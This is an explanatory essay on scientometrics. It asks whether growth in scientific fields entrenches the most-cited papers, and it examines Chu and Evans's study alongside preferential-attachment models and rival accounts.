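# Whether attention concentrates on established work as scientific fields grow

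## What citations measure and what a canon is

Scientific publishing has grown exponentially for more than a century. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *The Science of Science*, estimate that the number of papers doubles roughly every twelve years, and only the two world wars interrupted the trend. At that rate, about half of all papers are less than twelve years old. Physics has grown at much the same rate as science as a whole, so new fields alone do not explain the growth.

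In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) argue that new ideas replace old ones more slowly when a field publishes many more papers each year. With so many papers, they argue, readers have too little time to weigh unfamiliar ideas and return to the works they already know. One might expect the opposite, because each additional paper is another chance for an important idea to appear. The question matters for old disciplines and for young, fast-growing ones such as AI safety research, which studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most of the evidence consists of citation counts, so interpreting it requires knowing what a citation is evidence of.

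### Citations as a trace of attention

A citation is a formal reference from one work to another, exact enough for a reader to find the source. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the standard account of why scientists cite. His 1988 paper *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* distinguishes an instrumental function, which is to direct readers to the sources of a claim so that they can check it or learn more, from a symbolic one, which is to recognize the earlier author. On this account, scientists can claim a discovery as their own only by publishing it for others to use, and they receive acknowledgement from other scientists in return. An author who uses a result and hides the source commits plagiarism. Because the norm of citing sources is strong, scientists leave a fairly systematic record of what they used, which anyone can count.

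Wang and Barabási report that citation counts correlate with other signs of importance, including awards, reputation and peer ratings. In one survey of the 400 most-cited biomedical scientists, the great majority said that their most-cited paper was also their most important. A study of close to 2,000 authors at two universities had mixed results. Authors who compared two of their own papers picked the better-cited one as more relevant to their research. Authors who compared their own paper with somebody else's mostly picked their own, even when the other was among the most-cited papers in the field. This preference probably reflects how authors see their own work more than what citations measure.

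Citations do not record all influence, however. Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for cases where an idea becomes so familiar that people use it without naming its source. A physicist who differentiates a function does not cite Newton or Leibniz. Some references also indicate little influence. Researchers who examined by hand thirty articles on theoretical high-energy physics from 1968 to 1972 found that a substantial share of the references may have been perfunctory, merely acknowledging that other studies existed. Authors also cite papers to criticise or correct them, and a simple count does not separate these references from approving ones. Review articles, which summarise the work of others, tend to collect more citations than original research.

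A field may absorb an old idea and stop citing the paper behind it, so the list of most-cited papers can change even when the field's ideas have not. The list can also stay the same after researchers' interests have moved elsewhere, if they keep citing a famous paper out of courtesy.

*What do citation counts measure?* (Bornmann and Daniel, 2008) reviewed about thirty studies of why scientists cite, the earliest from the 1960s. Bornmann and Daniel judged many of the studies weak in method and hard to replicate, but found evidence that motives are not so random that citations lose their value as a measure of impact. This is somewhat reassuring for research on millions of papers, where odd motives may cancel out. A habit of citing famous papers because they are famous would not, and whether that habit grows with the size of a field is in dispute. Wang and Barabási describe each additional citation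 as an independent endorsement, but they also observe that scientists commonly discover papers through the reference lists of other papers. To that extent the endorsements are not independent, and a high count shows that a paper has a field's attention, not that many people separately judged it the best.

### Databases and fields

Most of the evidence comes from three citation databases. Web of Science, a commercial product of Clarivate, grew out of the Science Citation Index that Eugene Garfield founded in the 1960s. OpenAlex is a free catalogue that the non-profit OurResearch launched in 2022, after Microsoft closed a similar one. SciSciNet is a dataset for research on science itself. It originally drew on Microsoft's catalogue, and it adds links from papers to patents and grants, along with ready-made measures.

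The databases differ in how they sort papers into fields. Web of Science gives each paper the subject or subjects of the journal that published it. OpenAlex uses a program to assign each paper a topic based on features such as its title, abstract and references, and each topic belongs to a subfield and a broader field. SciSciNet uses the field labels that Microsoft's software assigned to individual papers. A study of neural networks in a cardiology journal may therefore be classified as medicine in one database and computer science in another.

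A claim about large fields depends on how the fields are defined. Chu and Evans use the 241 subjects of Web of Science. Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, also use Web of Science but combine its contents into four very broad groups, including health and the humanities. Chu and Evans concede that progress may now happen in specialities smaller than their subjects, but they reply that the subjects match the divisions between journals and between university departments, and that departments train students and decide promotions along those lines.

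### The canon, and two ways of measuring it

Field size means the number of papers a field publishes in a given year, so a discipline with centuries of literature counts as small if it publishes little now.

The canon is the small set of papers that a field cites most and expects its members to know. Citations are easy to count, but expectations are harder to measure because the evidence for them is in reading lists, course sequences and examiners' questions, which citation databases do not record. Researchers therefore approximate the canon with a citation cut-off. Chu and Evans use both the fifty most-cited papers in a subject and the top 0.1 per cent. These cut-offs are imperfect because a laboratory method can be cited an enormous number of times by people who have never discussed it in a seminar, and students may still have to learn a founding idea long after authors have stopped citing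 it.

Two statistics do most of the work in this literature. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, measures how unequally papers share citations. To calculate it, take the gap in citations between every possible pair of papers, add up the gaps, and divide by the number of papers multiplied by the total number of citations:

G = (sum of the gaps between all pairs) ÷ (number of papers × total citations)

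Suppose a field has five papers, which receive 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 citations in a year, 20 in all. The ten gaps between pairs of papers are 6, 7, 8 and 9 (between the top paper and the others), then 1, 2 and 3, then 1 and 2, and finally 1. They add up to 40. Dividing this by the number of papers times the total number of citations (5 × 20 = 100) gives a Gini coefficient of 0.4. If each paper had received four citations, every gap would be zero and the coefficient would be 0. If one paper had received all 20, the gaps would add up to 80 and the coefficient would be 0.8. That is the maximum for five papers, and the maximum approaches 1 as the number of papers grows.

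The coefficient gives no information about which paper is on top. For that one needs a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how far two rankings agree. The version that Chu and Evans use is Spearman's. When there are no ties, it comes from the difference d between each paper's rank in one year and its rank in the next, with n for the number of papers:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

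The table follows the same five papers into two possible second years.

| Paper | Year 1 | Year 2, if B overtakes A | Year 2, if the order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rank correlation with year 1 | | 0.9 | −1 |

Citation inequality is the same in every column, but the ranking of papers goes from nearly unchanged to reversed. A field can therefore have very unequal citations and still replace its most cited papers every year.

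As a field grows, its Gini coefficient may change simply because the total numbers of papers and citations have changed, a distortion that Kim and colleagues call marginals bias. Citations come in whole units, so when a field has fewer citations than papers, some papers must receive none. In Kim and colleagues' data, the 369,712 humanities articles published between 1996 and 2014 received only 90,401 citations within two years of publication. Even if no article had received more than one, about three-quarters would have received none, and the Gini coefficient would have been about 0.76. Health articles averaged 3.4 citations, so a nearly even spread was possible in that field.

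### Price and Merton

Derek de Solla Price, a British-born physicist and historian of science, was the first person to measure any of this systematically. According to Wang and Barabási, he was teaching mathematics at Raffles College in Singapore in 1949 when its library received a full set of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*. The library had no building yet, so Price kept the volumes by his bed. He read through them and noticed that the heights of his piles, one for each decade, grew exponentially. By 1961 he had found the same pattern in counts of journals, scientists and abstracts. He also predicted, wrongly, that the growth would begin to level off soon after the 1950s.

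Price next used data from Garfield's early index to count by hand how many papers had one citation, how many had two, and so on. Most papers had very few, and a handful had a great many. The number of papers with c citations fell off roughly as 1/c³, which means that papers with a hundred citations were about a thousand times rarer than papers with ten. Later researchers have argued over which formula fits best, but not over the lopsided shape. In 1976 Price showed that this shape would arise if papers gained citations in proportion to those they already had, a process now usually called preferential attachment.

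In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton examined the distribution of credit among scientists. He drew on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who said repeatedly that famous scientists receive too much credit and unknown ones too little. They pointed in particular to joint papers by scientists of unequal reputation and to discoveries that two people make independently. In both cases the work is the same or nearly the same, so a difference in quality can hardly explain the difference in credit. Merton named the pattern the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to everyone who already has. He thought the laureates' testimony credible because they themselves benefited from the pattern.

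The geneticists Richard Lewontin and Jack Hubby published two articles back to back in the 1960s, based on work they had shared equally, and alternated the order of their names. According to Merton's second essay, the article with Lewontin as senior author had about 525 citations by 1985, while the one with Hubby as senior author had about 310. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the gap to Lewontin's greater fame among population geneticists. They may be right, but the articles also differed in content, since Hubby's described a method and Lewontin's gave the results of applying it.

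Merton also saw a possible benefit. He cited a finding that any one chemist read only about 0.5 per cent of the articles in chemistry journals. When scientists read so little of the literature, a well-known name on a paper may get a new idea noticed that would otherwise be missed. Deference to famous authors can therefore help new ideas gain attention more easily than deference to famous papers can.

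### Four claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of this subject often treat four separate claims as one: that citations are unequal, that the inequality is rising, that the same papers remain the most cited, and that progress is slowing. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person can accept the earlier ones and reject the later ones without contradiction.

Citations are unequally distributed. Merton quotes Garfield's figures for some nineteen million articles in the physical and biological sciences between 1961 and 1980, of which 0.3 per cent received more than a hundred citations. Of those cited at all, 58 per cent were cited exactly once. Wang and Barabási describe a later tally of 58 million papers, nearly half of which had never been cited.

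It is much less clear whether the inequality is rising. Wang and Barabási report that the most-cited one per cent of papers in the *Physical Review* journals took a steadily growing share of citations over about a century. Kim and colleagues studied four broad groups of fields from 1996 to 2014 and found an apparent decline in inequality. Most of the decline disappeared once they corrected for the growing totals, leaving inequality largely stable. The two studies cover different periods and use different measures, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. A self-reinforcing process also does not have to produce ever-growing inequality. Merton warned against extrapolating cumulative advantage without limit and expected other forces to check it, although he admitted that nobody had yet studied those forces systematically.

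To show that the same papers stay on top, one has to follow particular papers from year to year, as the rank correlation does. I call this tendency

 entrenchment. It could set in while the Gini coefficient stood still, if the leaders kept their places and nobody's share changed. The coefficient could also rise in a field where a different paper took the lead every year.

The largest inferential leap is from entrenchment to slower progress. Chu and Evans themselves give a counterexample. The most-cited article in molecular biology every year since 1982 is a 1976 paper describing a method for measuring small quantities of protein, yet hardly anyone would call the field stagnant over that period. Laboratories keep citing the method while the biology changes. A stable canon might even be a sign of health. The *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*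 raises the possibility that young fields try various lines of inquiry until they settle on a fruitful canon, which then supports their growth.

Chu and Evans nonetheless suspect that large fields are missing new paradigms, and they report that new papers in such fields score lower on the disruption index. A work scores high on this index when later papers cite it without citing its references. Wang and Barabási, in a book of the same year, call science "fresher and more energetic than ever". Part of their case is that the number of papers per scientist has held roughly steady as science has grown. But this measure only counts papers, and the two sides disagree about whether a paper today adds as much to knowledge as one did fifty years ago.

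## Theories of how growth could entrench established papers

Price's 1976 model explains how citations can become very unequal even if no paper is better than another and the field never changes size. Later theories of entrenchment either add to that model or describe conditions under which it no longer holds.

### Preferential attachment

Price's *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* begins with an urn model. In it, each of 1,200 papers has an urn with one red ball and one black ball. A red draw counts as a success, such as a citation, and the ball goes back into the urn with one more red ball. A black draw ends the draws for that paper. The chance of success is therefore 1/2 on the first draw, 2/3 on the second and 3/4 on the third. Although all the urns start out the same, on average 600 papers finish with no success, 200 with one, 100 with two and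 60 with three, while about a dozen reach 99 or more.

In the Pólya urn, an older version of this game, drawing a black ball counts as a failure and adds another black ball, so failure makes further failure more likely. Price dropped this penalty because he reasoned that going uncited is not an event, and so not a failure. His version keeps the part of Merton's Gospel verse about giving to those who have, but not the part about taking away from those who have not.

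He then applied the idea to a growing literature:

1. Each paper starts with one success, its own publication. Otherwise an uncited paper could never receive a first citation.
2. New papers arrive and bring references with them.
3. These references fall on existing papers in proportion to the successes they already have. A paper with nine citations, and so ten successes, is ten times as likely to receive the next one as an uncited paper.
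4. The new papers join the pool, and the process repeats.

In a single year papers receive about one citation each on average. With that average, the fraction of papers with n successes is

f(n) = 4 ÷ (n × (n + 1) × (n + 2))

The rule then predicts that over one year two-thirds of papers receive no citations and one-sixth receive exactly one. For large n, the fraction of papers with n citations falls off as 1/n³, close to the pattern Price had reported earlier. Over a longer period the average number of citations rises and the fraction should fall more gradually, close to 1/n², while over three months it should fall much more steeply, at about 1/n⁶. Price's data gave exponents of 3.2 for one year, 2.1 for five years and 5.3 for a quarter. The fit is good for such a simple rule, although the five-year and quarterly figures came from hand counts of only about 6,000 papers each.

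The formula depends on the average number of citations per paper, but not on the number of papers. If a field grew a hundredfold and its average stayed the same, the same proportion of its papers would be famous. Preferential attachment therefore explains why citations are unequal, but not why they would be more unequal in larger fields.

It also doesn't fix the ranking of individual papers. The formula gives the number of papers at each level of citation, regardless of which papers they are. The leading paper is the most likely to receive each new citation, but a close rival can still overtake it by chance. Krapivsky and Redner, in *Statistics of Lead Changes in Popularity-Driven Systems*, simulated networks that grew to 100,000 nodes, with each new node linking to one earlier node. If the nodes are papers and the links are citations, the most-cited paper changed about five times on average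 over a network's history.

Late papers had almost no chance of leading. Krapivsky and Redner found that the leader was one of the ten earliest nodes about 90 per cent of the time, and outside the first thirty less than 1 per cent of the time. The first node, which had a small head start, kept the lead throughout in about 28 per cent of cases. When they removed the bias towards popular nodes, the lead changed about as often, but among a wider group of nodes. Godrèche, Grandclaude and Luck (2009), in *Statistics of leaders and lead changes in growing networks*, estimated that without the bias about 65 per cent of lead changes promote a node that has never led before.

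These simulations leave out differences in quality. *On leaders and condensates in a growing network* (2010) describes a model in which each node also has a "fitness". In its most extreme form, the fittest node attracts every new link, so a fitter latecomer can take over at once. Real fields presumably lie between this case and the simulations without quality differences.

In these models, time is counted in papers published rather than years, so a field that doubles its yearly output goes through the same history in half the time. If two fields have equally large literatures, the leading papers should therefore change slightly more often per year in the one that publishes more each year. A theory in which growth entrenches the leading papers needs some additional mechanism.

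### Chu's theory of durable dominance

Johan Chu first developed such a theory for companies in *Durable Dominance* (2014). Chu asked why Fidelity and Vanguard still led the American mutual fund market in 2009, even though the number of funds had grown almost thirtyfold since 1976. Economists would normally expect so many new competitors to weaken the leaders.

Chu's model begins with a closed market in which each firm's revenue rises or falls by a random percentage in every period. Even if all the firms start out equal, one or two eventually become much larger than the rest. But runs of good or bad luck compound, so the leader eventually loses its place. Chu then lets many new firms enter, most of them much smaller than the leader. A customer can compare the offers of one leader and ten near-rivals, but nobody compares them all when there are a hundred near-rivals, so each near-rival finds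 it harder to stand out. The near-rivals also have to use more of their resources to compete with one another, which leaves them fewer to challenge the leader.

The mutual fund data fitted this account. The arrival of a similar fund reduced the yearly flow of money into 96.5 per cent of existing funds, while the top 1.3 per cent gained almost $70 million each on average. Chu (2018), in *A Theory of Durable Dominance*, added that entry can protect a leader even when it brings the leader no direct benefit. With more competitors, the smaller firms change size by smaller amounts, so none of them makes the large jump needed to overtake the leader. In his simulations, this considerably lengthened the time the leader could expect to stay on top.

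Chu suggested in the dissertation that popular ideas could become entrenched in the same way as firms if the number of competing ideas rose quickly. The comparison is only partly convincing. An investor cannot put the same dollar into two funds, whereas an author can cite an old paper and a new one in the same sentence. Papers also have no budgets for fending off rivals. But the limit on how many alternatives people can compare applies to papers as well as firms.

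### Overloaded readers and colliding ideas

Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms for science. The first concerns readers. When papers arrive faster than people can consider them on their merits, reviewers and readers judge new work by its relation to well-known examples. An idea that resembles nothing familiar is then less likely to get past reviewers, be read or be cited. Authors anticipate this, so they present their work as a contribution to a famous line of research and cite its best-known papers. These citations serve as what the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe called "intellectual badges", by which readers can recognize the kind of work they are looking at. Some authors may avoid very unfamiliar ideas altogether. As a result, each additional paper brings more citations to the canon.

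The second mechanism is competition for attention among ideas that spread at the same time, which Chu and Evans explain with a sandpile model. Each grain dropped on the pile represents a new idea, and an avalanche represents that idea's spread from reader to reader. If the sand settles before each new grain falls, the pile eventually reaches a state in which a single grain can set off an avalanche across its whole surface. If the grains fall quickly, many small avalanches run into one another and no single grain can reshape the pile. Similarly, when too many ideas are spreading at once, none spreads across the whole field.

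The two mechanisms can operate separately. Overload works against unfamiliar ideas in particular, and reviewers who deliberately favoured novelty might offset it. Interference would hold back familiar and unfamiliar ideas alike, even if every reader were open-minded. The sandpile is an analogy, and it gives no estimate of how many papers a year would be too many.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each researcher reads 50 new papers a year, chosen at random.

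| | Small field | Large field |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 500 | 50,000 |
| New papers a year | 500 | 50,000 |
| Average readers per new paper | 50 | 50 |
| Share of the field that reads it | 10% | 0.1% |
| New papers that two researchers have both read, on average | 5 | 0.05 |

A new paper has as many readers in the large field as in the small one. But two researchers in the small field have read about five of the same new papers, while most pairs in the large field have read none in common. Those pairs have to use older work if they want to refer to something they both know.

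Growth also widens the gap in annual citations between a new paper and the leading one. Suppose a fifth of each year's papers cite the leading paper, which gives it 100 citations a year in the small field and 10,000 in the large one. A new paper that received five citations in its first year, and twice as many each year after that, would need a little over four years to match the leader in the small field and about eleven in the large one. Its citations would have to keep doubling while other new papers competed for the same readers.

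These results depend on everyone in the large field being part of a single audience. If the field consisted of a hundred specialities of 500 people each, and everyone read only within their own speciality, a new paper would again reach 10 per cent of its audience. Specialisation could therefore remove much of the problem, although researchers might still hear little about work in other specialities.

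From the two mechanisms Chu and Evans draw six predictions, and they report that citation records bear out all of them. In years when a field publishes many papers, compared with years when it publishes few:

1. New citations are more likely to go to the most-cited papers.
2. The list of most-cited papers changes less from year to year.
3. A new paper is less likely ever to join the canon.
4. The new papers that do join it do not get there through a gradual build-up of citations.
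5. A larger proportion of new papers develop existing ideas, and a smaller proportion disrupt them.
6. A new paper is less likely to be highly disruptive.

The fourth prediction differs most clearly from Price's model, in which success accumulates step by step. If papers can't build success that way in a large field, a new paper can enter the canon only by getting the attention of much of the field almost at once. A famous author or a prominent journal would then matter more, since either can bring a paper many readers before it has any citations.

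### Growth could also displace old papers

Pan, Petersen and colleagues (2018), in *The memory of science*, start from the same flood of papers but build a model in which growth works against old literature. The chance that a new paper cites an earlier one depends on two things multiplied together:

weight = (7 + citations so far) × (papers published in its year)⁵

The first part is preferential attachment. The second favours papers from years with more publications, which in a growing field are the recent years. At the 3.3 per cent yearly growth that Pan and colleagues use, a paper is only about a fifth as likely to receive the next citation as an equally cited paper published ten years later. A famous paper's high citation count can offset this disadvantage for a while, but the disadvantage grows every year. It is larger when the field grows faster, so the leading papers should then change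 more often.

The model is not independent evidence that growth displaces old papers, because Pan and colleagues built the displacement into the formula. They chose the constant 7 to fit the observed ages of references. The fifth power is also a strong assumption. If yearly output suddenly doubled, papers published after the doubling would gain a 32-fold advantage over equally cited papers published before it.

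Another step in the model has the opposite effect. After citing a paper, authors also cite some of the works in its reference list, which are usually older. In the standard version, about one citation in five is made this way. When Pan and colleagues raised the proportion to two in five, the newest and oldest papers lost attention to middle-aged ones, and citations became more unequal.

Attention in real science has shifted in a similar direction. Pan and colleagues examined 838 million references from 1965 to 2012 and found that a falling share went to work less than about six years old. In the natural sciences, the share going to work between roughly six and fifty years old rose by about 24 per cent. The share going to still older work fell until 2000 and then rose slightly. The formula implies the decline of very old papers, which lasted several decades, but Chu and Evans's account of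 overloaded readers better fits the decline in attention to recent papers. A fifteen-year-old paper can already be canonical, so these ages don't show whether the same papers remain the most cited.

### Too much to learn, or too quick to agree

Progress could also slow for reasons that have little to do with how many papers appear each year. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones proposed that researchers have to learn much of what earlier generations found before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, they must either train for longer or master a narrower area, and narrower experts need larger teams to solve broad problems. Jones found that inventors listed on patents had become older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams.

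On this account, the difficulty comes from accumulated knowledge, whereas Chu and Evans attribute it to the number of papers published each year. A field that had published modestly for two centuries could have a lot for students to learn without producing more new papers than researchers could read. In a new field that suddenly became popular, researchers could struggle to keep up with new papers even though students had little earlier work to learn. The burden of knowledge can also slow a field whose most-cited papers change constantly.

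The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a different danger in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). His simulated scientists choose between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is slightly better. In each round, they test the method they believe is better, share the results with their contacts and revise their beliefs. If everyone sees everyone else's results, a few unlucky early trials can lead the whole community to abandon the new method, and nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake. In a loosely connected community, misleading results spread more slowly, so some scientists keep testing the new method. The community then settles on the better method more often, though it takes longer.

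In these models, a community settles on a method too early because its members know too much about one another's work, which is almost the opposite of the worry about papers that nobody has time to read. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that limiting communication helps mainly when the better method is hard to identify, for instance because the community is small and gathers little data. More researchers produce more evidence in the models, so growth tends to protect against premature agreement, and the danger is greatest while a field is small and closely connected.

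### The case for a stable canon

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave reasons to value a lasting canon, which the preceding accounts all treat as a sign that something is wrong. He argued that scientists in a mature field share exemplars, which are solved problems that students learn to imitate. Because these scientists do not have to defend their foundations in every publication, they can work on narrow questions in a depth that would otherwise be impossible. Before Newton, writers on optics had no common starting point, and each felt obliged to rebuild the subject from the beginning.

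Kuhn also thought that consensus helps bring about its own replacement, because scientists with precise expectations can recognise when a result does not fit. If such anomalies persist, confidence in the exemplars weakens, and a rival approach may take over. A long period with the same leading papers could therefore be a productive one between two upheavals.

Kuhn, like Chu and Evans, holds that scientists interpret new work through familiar examples. The two accounts differ over whether a field can still abandon those examples when they stop working. Kuhn's argument requires that enough people notice an anomaly and take it seriously. If an anomaly reaches only 0.1 per cent of a very large field, the correction he described may never start. A stable ranking of papers is compatible with either view, so choosing between them requires knowing whether the field is still solving its problems and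 responding to results that contradict its expectations.

### An observation that would separate the accounts

These theories are hard to tell apart because a field's size, accumulated literature and age usually increase together. The most useful case would be a field whose yearly output doubled within a few years, before its accumulated literature had grown much, because the theories predict different things about its most-cited papers.

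| Account | Expected effect of a sudden doubling in yearly output |
|---|---|
| Preferential attachment alone | Early leaders trade places slightly more often, and late papers still rarely lead |
| Chu and Evans | The leaders keep their places longer, and even researchers trained before the change cite them more |
| Pan and colleagues | Older leaders lose their places sooner to papers from the larger years |
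| Burden of knowledge | Little changes at first, because students have hardly more to learn |
| Zollman's models | Nothing changes unless researchers also share their results more widely |

Researchers who trained before the doubling are especially informative because they learned the older literature under the earlier conditions. A sudden change in what they cite would suggest that the cause was the flow of new papers rather than their education.

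A more stable list of the most-cited papers would not be enough to confirm Chu and Evans's explanation, because chance affects rankings less when citation counts are higher, even if reading habits stay the same. Suppose that two papers in a small field average 10 and 12 citations a year. Chance moves each count by about three in either direction, so the papers often swap places. In a field a hundred times larger, the same papers might average 1,000 and 1,200 citations, give or take about 30, and would almost never swap.

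How quickly new papers rise is a better test. If papers join the most cited by gradually accumulating citations, this should take longer in a larger field, where the leading papers are further ahead. Chu and Evans instead expect that as a field grows, papers will no longer be able to reach the top gradually, and the few that still get there will do so quickly.

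## The cross-field study of field size and the most-cited papers

Chu and Evans compared fields of very different sizes and followed each one as it grew, since they had no field whose output suddenly doubled. They used 90,637,277 papers published between 1960 and 2014 and 1,821,810,360 citations from Web of Science, and treated the database's 241 subjects as fields. For each subject in each year, they counted how often the subject's new papers cited each paper in that subject. They excluded citations from other subjects, so a statistics paper that biologists cite often would rank low if statisticians had stopped citing it.

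### Citation shares, rankings and decay

Electrical and electronic engineering is the largest subject in the data. As it grew from about 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, its most-cited papers received a larger share of its citations.

| Papers published in the year | Share of top 0.1% | Share of top 1% | Share of bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
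| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The bottom half's share of citations hardly changed between 50,000 and 100,000 papers a year, so the leading papers' gain came mainly from those in the middle.

These shares probably leave out papers that nobody cited in the year in question, because otherwise the bottom half could hardly have received 43.7 per cent of citations. If every paper in the bottom half had exactly one citation, cited papers averaged about 1.1 citations at the smallest field size and nearly 2.5 at the larger ones. An average of 1.1 leaves little room for inequality when every paper has at least one citation, so part of the increase may be marginals bias.

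Chu and Evans tested whether the same papers stayed on top by calculating the rank correlation of each subject's fifty most-cited papers from one year to the next. Across all subjects, the fitted correlation rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in a field with 100,000. If all fifty papers stayed on the list, a paper would typically move about 18 places in the smaller field and about 10 in the larger, compared with about 20 in a random shuffle. The order is therefore close to random from year to year in a small field and much steadier in a very large one, though papers there still move around a good deal.

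Chu and Evans attribute this stability to differences in how quickly papers' annual citations fall. They grouped papers by field size and citation rank, then estimated what share of its citations each group kept the following year. When a field published about 100,000 papers in a year, the most-cited 1 per cent lost no citations on average. Papers just below them lost about 17 per cent a year, and those from about the fifth percentile down lost nearly a quarter. In small fields, the most-cited papers lost citations at much the same rate as the rest.

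New papers in large fields were also less likely ever to reach the top 0.1 per cent, even for a single year. Matt Clancy notes in *Science is getting harder*, a review of evidence on scientific progress, that papers once had a better than 0.1 per cent chance of doing so. This implies some turnover, since more papers can reach the top if they replace one another over time. In the largest fields, the chance has fallen below 0.1 per cent.

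Papers that reached the top 0.1 per cent got there sooner in large fields. For papers published in 1980, a regression across subjects gives a median wait of nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a field with 100,000. The figure for the large field is doubtful, because a straight line that falls this steeply soon predicts negative waiting times. It would also mean that the typical successful paper collected its citations within months of publication, which seems very fast for 1980.

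The general pattern still fits Chu and Evans's prediction that papers in large fields do not reach the canon by gradually accumulating citations. In Axios's *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021), Chu said that entry to the canon in such fields is "predetermined socially rather than scholarly". The study doesn't establish this, because it did not measure authors' fame or journals' prestige. Some of the fast risers may have been important papers whose value was obvious at once.

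Chu and Evans's other two predictions concern disruption, and the evidence for them depends on an index that is itself in dispute.

### Separating field size from the passage of time

Most fields have grown over the decades, so comparing large fields with small ones partly means comparing recent years with earlier ones. The regressions in the paper's supplement are meant to separate field size from calendar year. They give each subject its own baseline, so mathematics, for example, is compared only with mathematics in other years. They also adjust for calendar year, either as a steady trend or separately for each year.

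In both versions, a tenfold increase in the number of papers raises the rank correlation by about 0.09. In the headline figures, the correlation rises from 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 at 100,000, or about 0.245 per tenfold increase. Allowing for subject and year therefore removes nearly two-thirds of the apparent effect. With the smaller estimate, the correlation would rise from 0.25 to only about 0.43 over the same range.

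Chu and Evans say a tenfold increase in field size has an effect similar to 15 years of field maturation. Over the whole period, however, time has the larger effect. A field that doubled every twelve years, like science as a whole, would have grown about 23-fold between 1960 and 2014. According to the regression with a steady trend, that growth would raise the rank correlation by about 0.12, and the passage of 54 years would raise it by about 0.32.

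Calendar year is a proxy for everything that changed over those decades, including the length of reference lists, the use of online search and the age of scientists. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes later research, co-authored by Evans, which found that older scientists prefer familiar references. An ageing workforce could keep old papers at the top of the rankings even if the number of new papers stayed the same.

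The adjustment for time is also imperfect. The regression gives each subject its own baseline and assumes a steady yearly trend, which accounts for the ageing of fields only if every field's canon settles at the same constant rate. If a canon settles quickly in a field's early years, when output is also growing fast, the estimated effect of size may include some of that settling. Chu and Evans looked for subjects in which size and year were less closely linked. Among the ten largest subjects, the correlation was lowest in biochemistry and molecular biology, at 0.32, and the citation patterns there were similar to those in the other subjects. This is useful evidence that size matters, although it comes from a small number of subjects.

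The causation could also run the other way, with a fruitful canon attracting researchers and making a field grow. Chu and Evans say they cannot rule this out directly. They doubt that a field's first canon could guide its exploration well for many decades, but this argument is theoretical and they don't test it. One test would be to check whether rankings usually stabilize before or after a field expands.

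### Veteran authors

Chu and Evans also checked whether authors who trained in a small field cite differently once it has grown. For electrical and electronic engineering, they compared each author's citations at different field sizes, again allowing for calendar year. When the field published ten times as many papers, a citation by the same author was 1.8 percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 0.1 per cent and 2.2 points less likely to go to one in the bottom half.

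Chu and Evans then compared the effect of the field's current size with that of its size when each author first published. The effect of current size was 16 to 30 times larger. This counts against the idea that training alone explains the pattern, and it fits their account of overloaded readers. It could also fit other explanations, such as reviewers demanding references to famous papers or the leading papers becoming relevant to more kinds of work.

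The change within individual authors is smaller than the change in the field as a whole. Over the tenfold growth shown in the table above, the share of citations going to the top 0.1 per cent rose by 4.2 points in the field and 1.8 points within authors. The share going to the top 1 per cent rose by 8.1 points in the field and 2.1 points within authors. The within-author figures are adjusted for year. New authors or the passage of time must account for much of the rest. Chu and Evans report these regressions for only one subject, so veterans in other subjects may have behaved differently.

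### How much stability could come from chance

Some of this stability could arise because chance has a smaller effect on high citation counts. We can estimate how much by assuming that each paper has a constant underlying citation rate and that its yearly count follows a Poisson distribution with that rate as its mean. *Uncovering the dynamics of citations of scientific papers* (2014) also models new citations as Poisson draws, but with rates that change over time.

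The table gives an original calculation based on this assumption, not a published result. The middle column compares two papers whose expected counts differ by 20 per cent, counting ties as half. The last column gives the correlation between two years' citation counts for a group of papers whose underlying rates have a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the average.

| Average citations a year (m) | How often a paper expected to get m beats one expected to get 1.2m | Correlation between years |
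|---|---|---|
| 10 | about one year in three | 0.29 |
| 100 | about one year in eleven | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | about one year in 100,000 | 0.98 |

The correlations come from dividing the variance due to real differences between papers by the total variance. Real differences contribute (0.2m)², or 0.04m², and Poisson variation contributes m, so

r = 0.04m² ÷ (0.04m² + m) = m ÷ (m + 25)

Moving from 10 citations a year to 100 raises the correlation by about 0.5, roughly as much as the increase from 0.25 to 0.74 in Chu and Evans's data. The close match is partly a coincidence, because the 20 per cent spread is invented. The formula also describes citation counts in a fixed group of papers, whereas Chu and Evans correlated ranks in a list they redrew each year. Still, the calculation shows that stability can increase greatly without any change in readers' behaviour.

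Chu and Evans acknowledge that random fluctuations in citations can change rankings, but they report no correction for the fluctuations mattering less when citation counts are high. Their controls for subject and year do not solve this problem, because a subject's leading papers usually receive more citations in years when the subject has more papers. Even the smaller estimate of 0.09 may therefore include some effect of chance.

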